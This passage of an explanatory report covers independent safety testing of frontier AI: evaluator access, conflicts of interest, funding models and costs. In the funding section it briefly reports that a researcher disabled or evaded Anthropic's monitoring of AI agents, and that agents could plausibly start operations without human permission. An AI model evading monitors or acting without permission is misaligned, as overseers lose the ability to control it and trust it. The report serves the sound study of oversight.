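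METR also shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated the May incident. It paid the researcher a bounty, hired a head of security, planned to recruit a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its security consultants. It has not said what this cost. METR takes no payment from developers, so its donors presumably cover most of these costs. But an evaluator that charges fees would probably pass similar costs on to its clients.

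An embedded assessment avoids some of these risks because the sensitive material can stay on the developer's machines. The developer then pays for more of the security but has to rely less on the evaluator's defences.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for staff to know what they may tell outsiders. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

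Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. The three fired researchers warned in an open letter that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

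OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who is unsure what is allowed may tell evaluators less, which makes the assessment worse, or ask a lawyer before answering, which makes it slower. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

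### Embarrassing findings

An assessment may reveal that a safeguard works less well than the company has claimed. The developer then has to fix the problem and may lose customers or face questions from regulators. A confidentiality agreement does not always keep a report private. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a US court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites outsiders in takes on risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing.

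Developers have tried to control what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October 2026, although both companies had publicly supported independent reporting in September. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports.

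It can be hard to remove secrets from a report without damaging its safety findings. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal Anthropic data for a report, published in November 2026, on how quickly the company's AI was improving. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

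Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the published version of their report on the Hugging Face incident left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had drafted and edited it partly with a view to not deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

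### How restrictions weaken a test

Some security measures cost the developer money but barely limit the assessment. An evaluator can read the same code on a company laptop as on any other, and a developer may be willing to show more if the laptop stays in the building. Other measures, especially limits on whom evaluators can talk to, cost little but can hide a great deal from them.

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four assessors can read Slack, the messaging service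 OpenAI's staff use.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but checking each statement takes time on both sides.

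Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. It also noted that OpenAI had acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but welcomed the agreements because the company made them voluntarily.

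OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

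## Who does the testing, and who pays them?

A few hundred specialists, mostly in nonprofits and government institutes, do much of the independent safety testing of frontier models. Donors, taxpayers and the developers pay for it. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, now finds it harder to hire people than to raise money. It refuses fees from developers but still depends on them for access to unreleased models, so refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent.

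### How much of the testing outsiders do

Developers run most of the tests they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and those organisations' funders. It found that 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card, and the same outside organisations tend to appear in several developers' cards. These outside evaluators are funded largely by a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and their funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. Some had received funding from a developer whose models they helped to test.

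These numbers are only a rough guide to who does the testing. A count of evaluations gives the same weight to a question set that runs overnight and a review that takes several weeks. The count also depends on what developers disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a long proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party testing without naming the testers. Outsiders can't trace the funding of these unnamed testers.

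Coverage also varies by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* searched 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 outside sources for tests of issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting on these issues was sparse and often superficial. System cards therefore show more clearly who tests for dangerous abilities than who tests for everyday harms.

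### The suppliers

Nonprofit evaluators tend to specialise. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce emphasises tests that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Apollo Research concentrates on deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* counted Apollo among the nonprofits in January 2026 and estimated that it had 15 to 20 staff. If it is still that size, the six people it is placing inside OpenAI are about a third of its staff.

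Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. All eight are in the United States or Britain. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no sign that outsiders test Chinese models before release.

Private companies sell more specialised services. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards, and EquiStamp builds and runs tests. Recruiters such as Mercor and Outlier AI supply individual experts by the hour. A developer that hires experts this way usually designs the test and decides what to publish, so it gains their expertise but the testing isn't very independent.

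Large consultancies have recently entered the market. Anthropic chose Accenture for its first embedded assessment, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the deal as the start of a full-service evaluation practice. A consultancy has a large workforce used to handling clients' secrets. But it may have fewer people who understand how frontier models are trained, and it often sells the same client other services.

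Governments run some of the biggest testing teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That budget is roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024, though it also covers work other than testing models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluation team, formed in November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources. Both belong to a ten-member international network that coordinates methods and runs joint tests.

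| Organisation | Main interest | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control over AI agents | About 35 in summer 2026 | $13.6 million received in 2024; about $71 million pledged over six months in 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception by models | 15–20 in January 2026 | – |
| Redwood Research | Loss of control over AI systems | – | $2.9 million spent in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several kinds of serious risk | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |

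The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that the existing organisations could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit at once.

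### Why money has not ended the staff shortage

METR's funding has grown quickly. In 2024 it had revenue of $13,639,155 and spent $8,234,524, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, more than eight times its 2024 spending.

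The $13.6 million is one year's income, while the $71 million is money promised, which may arrive over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which would be right only if donors kept making new promises at the same pace.

METR once wrote in an appeal for donations that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By summer 2026 its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was telling Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

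Paying 35 people $500,000 a year each would cost $17.5 million a year, so $71 million would last about four years. The same amount would pay 70 people for two years, but METR would first have to find another 35 who could do the job.

Such people are scarce because most of those with the necessary knowledge work for developers, which want to retain them. An evaluator has to judge a company's arguments about its models' safety, and METR's appeal explains that these arguments increasingly depend on the details of how the company trained the models.

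METR has therefore had to match the developers' pay. It offered $158,000 to $276,000 in an advertisement from about late 2023. In 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offered $402,048 to $578,583 for someone to investigate incidents involving AI agents. The bottom of the new range is well above the top of the old one, but the jobs differ, so the rise for any one role may be larger or smaller. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's salaries are competitive with that, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary.

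Higher pay can also shift the shortage from one organization to another without reducing it. If METR hires a researcher from another evaluator, the field stays the same size. Hiring from a developer does add a researcher to the field, but often one who has to assess former colleagues' work and may own shares in the company. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Strict rules on conflicts of interest further reduce the already small number of people who can do the work.

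Training newcomers would enlarge the pool of evaluators, but it takes time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and turning contractors into permanent staff in the spring. Experienced evaluators then have to supervise the recruits as well as do their own assessments.

Meanwhile, the workload is growing. METR's measure of task length is close to saturation, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. METR is building a successor while continuing to test new models. It has also placed six people at Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff it had in the summer.

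*Frontier AI Auditing* expects that AI auditing will have to rely heavily on automation to be broad enough. But people still have to check the results, and the Hugging Face investigators ran short of time to do so.

### Five ways to pay

Fees from developers, free credits, donations and taxes all support external testing today. A pooled levy, in which developers would pay into a common fund that would hire the evaluators, is still a proposal.

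| Way of paying | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Free credits | The developer | The evaluator may lose them if relations sour |
| Donations | Donors choose whom to fund, developers whom to admit | Income can dry up suddenly |
| Taxes | The government | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
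| Pooled levy | The fund | It needs a law or the agreement of competing companies |

OpenAI says it offers its assessors compensation to keep the field well funded and sustainable, and that payment never depends on the results. Fees let an evaluator grow with demand instead of waiting for donors, and they put the cost on a company that profits from the model. When an evaluator declines payment, its donors in effect subsidise some of the world's most valuable companies.

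METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It previously allowed employees' donations as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

But METR does accept free credits for using developers' models. Hackers stole $600,000 of these credits, equal to about 7% of METR's total spending in 2024. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, the supply was so generous that METR's use had no natural ceiling. METR uses the credits for general research as well as assessments, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than a single test.

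Donations give an evaluator the most freedom to choose its questions. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Their money helped pay for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. A single developer would have had little reason to commission a comparison with its rivals.

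Donations are also unpredictable. Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, so it had to rely mainly on its savings. Part of the drop may be due to bookkeeping, since nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. But an organisation in that position can't safely promise a new employee a job for five years.

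Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for many of the cybersecurity datasets described earlier. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it by far the biggest funder of AI safety work, so a change in its priorities could affect many evaluators at once.

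Funding tests through taxes avoids dependence on both developers and rich donors. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating tests of frontier models as a public good, like official standards for weights and measures. Everyone benefits from knowing whether a model is dangerous, but no individual customer has enough reason to pay to find out. The paper calls for public institutes with legal protection from the companies they assess, and suggests paying top experts more than the market rate because their work is worth more to society than to an employer.

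A government may find it difficult to pay generous salaries. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps, political shifts and funding restrictions as reasons to keep the body that oversees evaluators outside the government. The same problems would affect a public testing institute that had to compete with METR's salaries.

A government can also pay others to do the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes tests that a government builds itself from those it commissions from contractors or funds through grants. METR, for example, gets some of its funding from the UK institute and a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. These arrangements let a government use specialists it could not easily hire, but they draw on the same few organisations.

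### Does payment by the tested company bias the findings?

An evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its client. Evaluators constantly make judgements, such as how hard to try to get past a safeguard, whether an ambiguous result deserves another week of work, and whether to call a weakness "serious" or "limited". If each judgement slightly favours the client, the report can be misleading even though every statement in it is defensible.

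Competition between evaluators can make this worse. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities. A bank that failed to get the top AAA rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed in 2008. A developer that can choose among several evaluators could shop around in the same way.

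The energy company Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron, and because of its consulting, it could end up auditing work it had helped to design. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that empirical research on auditing finds that such incentives systematically tilt results in favour of management.

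Stricter rules have not solved the problem. After Enron collapsed, the United States restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to their audit clients, but companies still pay their own auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work, found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022. That figure is weak evidence of bias because auditors can do careless work for reasons other than pleasing the client.

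The comparison with AI testing is imperfect and could understate or overstate the risk of leniency. Auditors of public companies work to detailed standards and under a regulator, whereas AI evaluators mostly work under private contracts, which leaves them more room to be lenient. But many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose main asset is their reputation for honesty, and donors could abandon one that looked compromised. The strongest historical examples are famous because they ended in disaster, so although they show that payment can corrupt an assessment, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

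Accenture, like Enron's auditor, has other business with the company it assesses. NPR reports that it already has a partnership with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A critical assessment could therefore harm sales that also benefit Accenture. Neither company's press release about the assessment mentioned this possible conflict. The companies could reduce it by keeping the two teams and their budgets separate and publishing the size of both contracts.

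### Dependence without fees

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may discourage it from publishing anything that could endanger its access. A nonprofit known for testing unreleased models would lose much of its influence, and perhaps some of its donors, if developers stopped inviting it.

METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of the people who worked on the assessment had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

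Evaluators' dependence on developers for access can affect the terms of a test as well as its conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra supports his claim. According to the evaluators' own standard, an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days, but OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and went ahead. An evaluator with a legal right to test the model could have insisted on more time.

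The Hugging Face investigation raised similar questions. In the blog post *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026), a security specialist, objects to OpenAI's credits and redactions, and to its feedback on the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", which the investigators used. Comments on clarity can improve a report, and comments on factual errors are normal in any audit, but comments on emphasis and tone are harder to justify because they concern how worried a reader should be.

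However, METR has also published findings unfavorable to the companies that gave it access. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks in early 2026 and, with modest effort, disabled or evaded the company's monitoring of its AI agents. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents at the companies it studied could plausibly start a small operation of their own without human permission. Anthropic later gave METR more access. These examples count against the idea that dependence on access always produces a flattering report, but they don't rule out bias, because outsiders can't see what METR chose to leave out.

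Donors can have a financial interest in the developers being tested. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR was compromised because the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, had invested in Anthropic. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and the stake was worth about $500 million by that November. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that his organisation had not received the shares.

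METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Protos' account also doesn't show that a donor influenced a METR report.

A broader version of the concern is more convincing, because donors who hold shares in developers can give more when those companies do well. Stan reports that the next wave of donations to AI safety depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If share prices fell after a serious accident, money for testing might shrink just as demand for it rose.

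### Rules for evaluators who take money

Some safeguards leave the payment in place but limit the harm it can do. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period, so that none becomes too attached to a single company, and creating a protected channel for reporting interference.

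These rules are cheap, but each has limits. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result in the current contract, but the evaluator can still hope to win another. Recusal works in a large firm, but a team of 15 may have only one person who understands a particular risk. Rotation needs several competent evaluators, so it cannot last long in a subject with only one or two specialists. Each new evaluator also has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, which takes time for both of them.

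The easiest improvement is probably for evaluators to publish their fees, the value of the free credits they receive and the share of their income that comes from each developer. A $200,000 contract matters little to an organisation with $70 million in pledges but could keep a small company in business. At present, readers usually cannot tell which is the case.

### The 2025 plan for a voluntary fund

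Koivula and Tlaie propose separating developers from their evaluators through an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide which evaluators qualify, with advice from industry and civil society.

At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so the contributions would have been:

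0.05% × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to the average audit fees of large American companies. If five developers joined, the fund would receive about $50 million to $250 million a year. Even the lower figure is six times what METR spent in 2024.

Under the plan, a developer unhappy with a report could not punish the evaluator by hiring someone else next time. Evaluators would have steadier income than donations provide, and the fund would grow automatically as companies spent more.

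The fund's main weakness is that companies could leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, to start the fund and provide the first money. If one large contributor withdrew after a damaging report, the fund could lose tens of millions of dollars, and its managers would know this when choosing evaluators. The fund would then face the pressure instead of individual evaluators, which is an improvement but not a complete solution.

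The formula could also charge a developer that rents most of its computing from a cloud provider much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. Capital spending covers assets that a company owns, such as buildings and computers, so the developer that rents would have little of it. A charge on total computing costs, owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to verify.

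### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers' contributions compulsory. They argue that a company engaged in a risky activity knows more about the risks than anyone else but may spend too little on understanding them, so it should pay for checks without controlling them.

Under the proposal, a law would require developers to pay in advance, according to how much testing their models need. A fund administrator, independent of both developers and evaluators, would collect the money. Approved evaluators would submit testing plans, and a committee would consider each evaluator's competence, security and staffing before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

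The administrator would pay evaluators at agreed stages, such as when they finish collecting data and when they deliver the final report. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since rewarding failures would encourage them to exaggerate. Regular reviews of their work would influence who got later assignments, so evaluators would compete on quality as well as price.

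Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block its use. The Hugging Face investigation could have used such a reserve to pay for computing instead of using OpenAI's credits. Another part would pay for training, shared methods and grants to new evaluators, which would address the staff shortage more directly than higher fees for existing organisations.

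Several people who wrote the proposal for a compulsory fund work for Humane Intelligence or the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations that evaluate AI could gain business from such a fund. The proposal therefore deserves careful examination, but these affiliations are not a reason to dismiss it.

The precedents cited for the plan support parts of it better than the whole. American public companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency decides whether a medicine is safe. Both cases show that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but neither uses a fund that assigns an evaluator to each company.

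Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer. It can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays, though it can also let the firm appoint the reviewer. The regulator uses these reviews when it has a reason to look at a firm, so they are a better model for investigating an incident than for testing every new release.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, shows that a voluntary one-off gift can protect an evaluator only while the money lasts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board's first six years, and it can't take the money back. Members have contracts with the trust, and Meta can't dismiss them. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

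### Insurers and customers as payers

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* considers other payers. Insurers could commission assessments before covering a developer, or businesses in high-stakes fields could pay for tests of the models they use. The paper says insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That gives them a reason to want an accurate report, even if it is unfavorable to the developer.

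That works best for risks that insurers understand and can afford. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI accidents, unlike car accidents, could be global and affect many parties at once, and that insurers would need clear liability laws before they could price the risk. An insurer cares mainly about the losses it would have to cover. If a policy excluded pandemics or capped the payout at $100 million, the insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough test of whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

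Business customers also tend to overlook risks that don't directly affect them. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions may pay to find out whether the model leaks account details, but it has much less reason to test whether the model helps strangers build weapons. Each bank might also hope that another will pay for the tests and share the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* found little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work and recommends more research instead of choosing one. It suggests that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. That expansion would depend on finding staff. If a fund suddenly offered $100 million to a few hundred specialists, much of the money would probably go into higher salaries at first.

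None of the alternative payers would automatically have access to unreleased models. A developer could contribute to a fund and still give its evaluators four days, a restricted version of the model and no contact with its engineers. Kokotajlo argues that changing the balance of power requires laws that mandate outside testing and specify how extensive it must be. A fund could achieve some of this by contract if it required developers to agree to minimum access before it assigned an evaluator. It would also have to assign evaluators well before a launch, because a two-month bidding process would not finish in time if evaluators got only two weeks' notice.

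## How large is the bill beside a developer's other spending?

External testing costs a frontier developer a tiny fraction of its revenue, but a thorough programme can add several percent to the cost of training one model. People who call the cost of testing negligible are usually thinking of cheap tests or very large budgets.

### Two early estimates

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), a response to the argument that mandatory testing would make the United States fall behind China, estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000. That would have added 0.12% to the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% to the $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.

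These training costs exclude staff and the computing needed to serve customers, so the share of the companies' total spending was even smaller. But $235,000 doesn't buy much testing. Active Site's laboratory trial cost eight times as much. Wilson gives red teaming, uplift studies and automated benchmarks as examples of testing but doesn't break down the sum. She called her calculation "back-of-the-napkin math" and argued that the cost would be incidental even if she was wrong by a significant factor.

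A year later the blogger Scott Alexander made a much higher estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR's annual budget was $5 million and Apollo's was $15 million, and raised the total to $25 million because companies pay more than nonprofits. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead.

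Alexander's guess for METR was too low, since METR had already spent $8.2 million in 2024. But he also counted everything the two nonprofits do, including general research, and compared a yearly budget with the cost of a single model. If a developer released five models a year, $25 million would come to $5 million per model.

Both writers expected training to become much more expensive. Wilson cited a forecast of $1 billion per model by 2027 and concluded that testing would become cheaper relative to training, but that hasn't happened for many models.

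### The cost of training a model in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (100 trillion trillion calculations) in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

We can roughly price 10²⁶ operations by assuming that an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the rate used in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

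10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2.50 = about $174 million

If the chips did half as much useful work, the price would double. Anthropic also uses several other kinds of chip and buys capacity in bulk, so it may pay quite different rates. The estimate covers computing for the finished model and leaves out salaries, data, experiments and abandoned attempts.

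For most of these models, $174 million is an upper limit, since they used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the operation count includes the later stages of training. For comparison, Anthropic said that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

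The largest models may have cost more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so Fable, one of its most capable, could be an exception. He considered 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0, which would cost $521 million at the same rates. He also guessed that a successor might need 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost $2.6 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, but even the highest is about a tenth of Alexander's lower figure for GPT-6, $25 billion.

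A typical Claude model from 2026 may therefore have cost no more to train than Gemini did in Wilson's comparison. Wilson's $235,000 would be 0.14% of $174 million, almost the same share as before. But external testing has become more ambitious since 2024, and the cost of running a benchmark on the best models has stayed flat or risen.

### What a thorough programme would add

The table combines the costs from earlier sections into an illustrative programme for one frontier model. The most expensive item is another laboratory trial like Active Site's. The table uses an assumed rate of $250 an hour for the embedded evaluators, roughly a $500,000 salary spread over 2,000 hours.

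| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trial | $1,900,000 | Published cost of Active Site's trial |
| Six embedded evaluators for four months | $960,000 | 3,840 hours at $250 |
| Developer's staff time to host them | $768,000 | Upper illustrative figure |
| Expert probing and red teaming | $443,200 | 800 hours from each of four kinds of expert, at Mercor's top rates |
| Computing | $400,000 | Estimated use in the Hugging Face investigation |
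| New dataset of 300 questions | $360,000 | Worked example |
| Total | $4,831,200 | |

Nobody has published a bill like this, and no developer is known to have bought the whole package for one model. Rounded to $5 million, the bill would add 2.9% to the cost of a $174 million training run. That is about 20 times the share implied by Wilson's figure. The trial and the dataset could also be used for later models. Without them, the programme would cost about $2.6 million, or 1.5% of the cost of the run.

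Free credits make the total less certain. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that margin, credits with a list price of $400,000 would cost the company about $60,000 to supply. But Anthropic also said customers wanted more computing than it had available, so the loss could be closer to the full $400,000.

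### Why the denominator decides the answer

The same testing bill can look trivial or substantial depending on what it is divided by.

| Compared with | Amount | $235,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small developer's training run (illustration) | $5 million | 4.7% | 100% | 500% |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations (estimate) | $174 million | 0.14% | 2.9% | 14% |
| A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations (estimate) | $521 million | 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
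| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 (estimate) | $5.93 billion | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 (disclosed) | $17 billion | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.15% |

Comparing the bill with the cost of a single training run shows how much testing adds to the price of producing one more model. The cost of a run can be hard to determine, because developers often improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

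Evaluators may need to test each such release because its abilities have changed. If three releases shared $174 million in training costs, each would account for $58 million, and a $5 million testing programme for each would add 8.6% to that.

Research spending is a better guide to what it costs to stay at the frontier. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. That would pay for 34 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so most of the money must go to other things, such as experiments, larger models and running Claude for the company's own staff. For a developer spending this much, another $5 million would add less than 0.1% to the half-year's computing bill.

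Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the tests, but it changes quickly. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and $11.6 billion over the next three months, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its revenue reached roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). A programme with a constant cost of $5 million would have fallen from 0.11% of quarterly revenue to 0.03% in half a year.

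A company with high revenue can still lose money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Six months of testing at $25 million a year would have increased that loss by 1.8%. Anthropic could easily have borrowed the money or paid it from savings, since it had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

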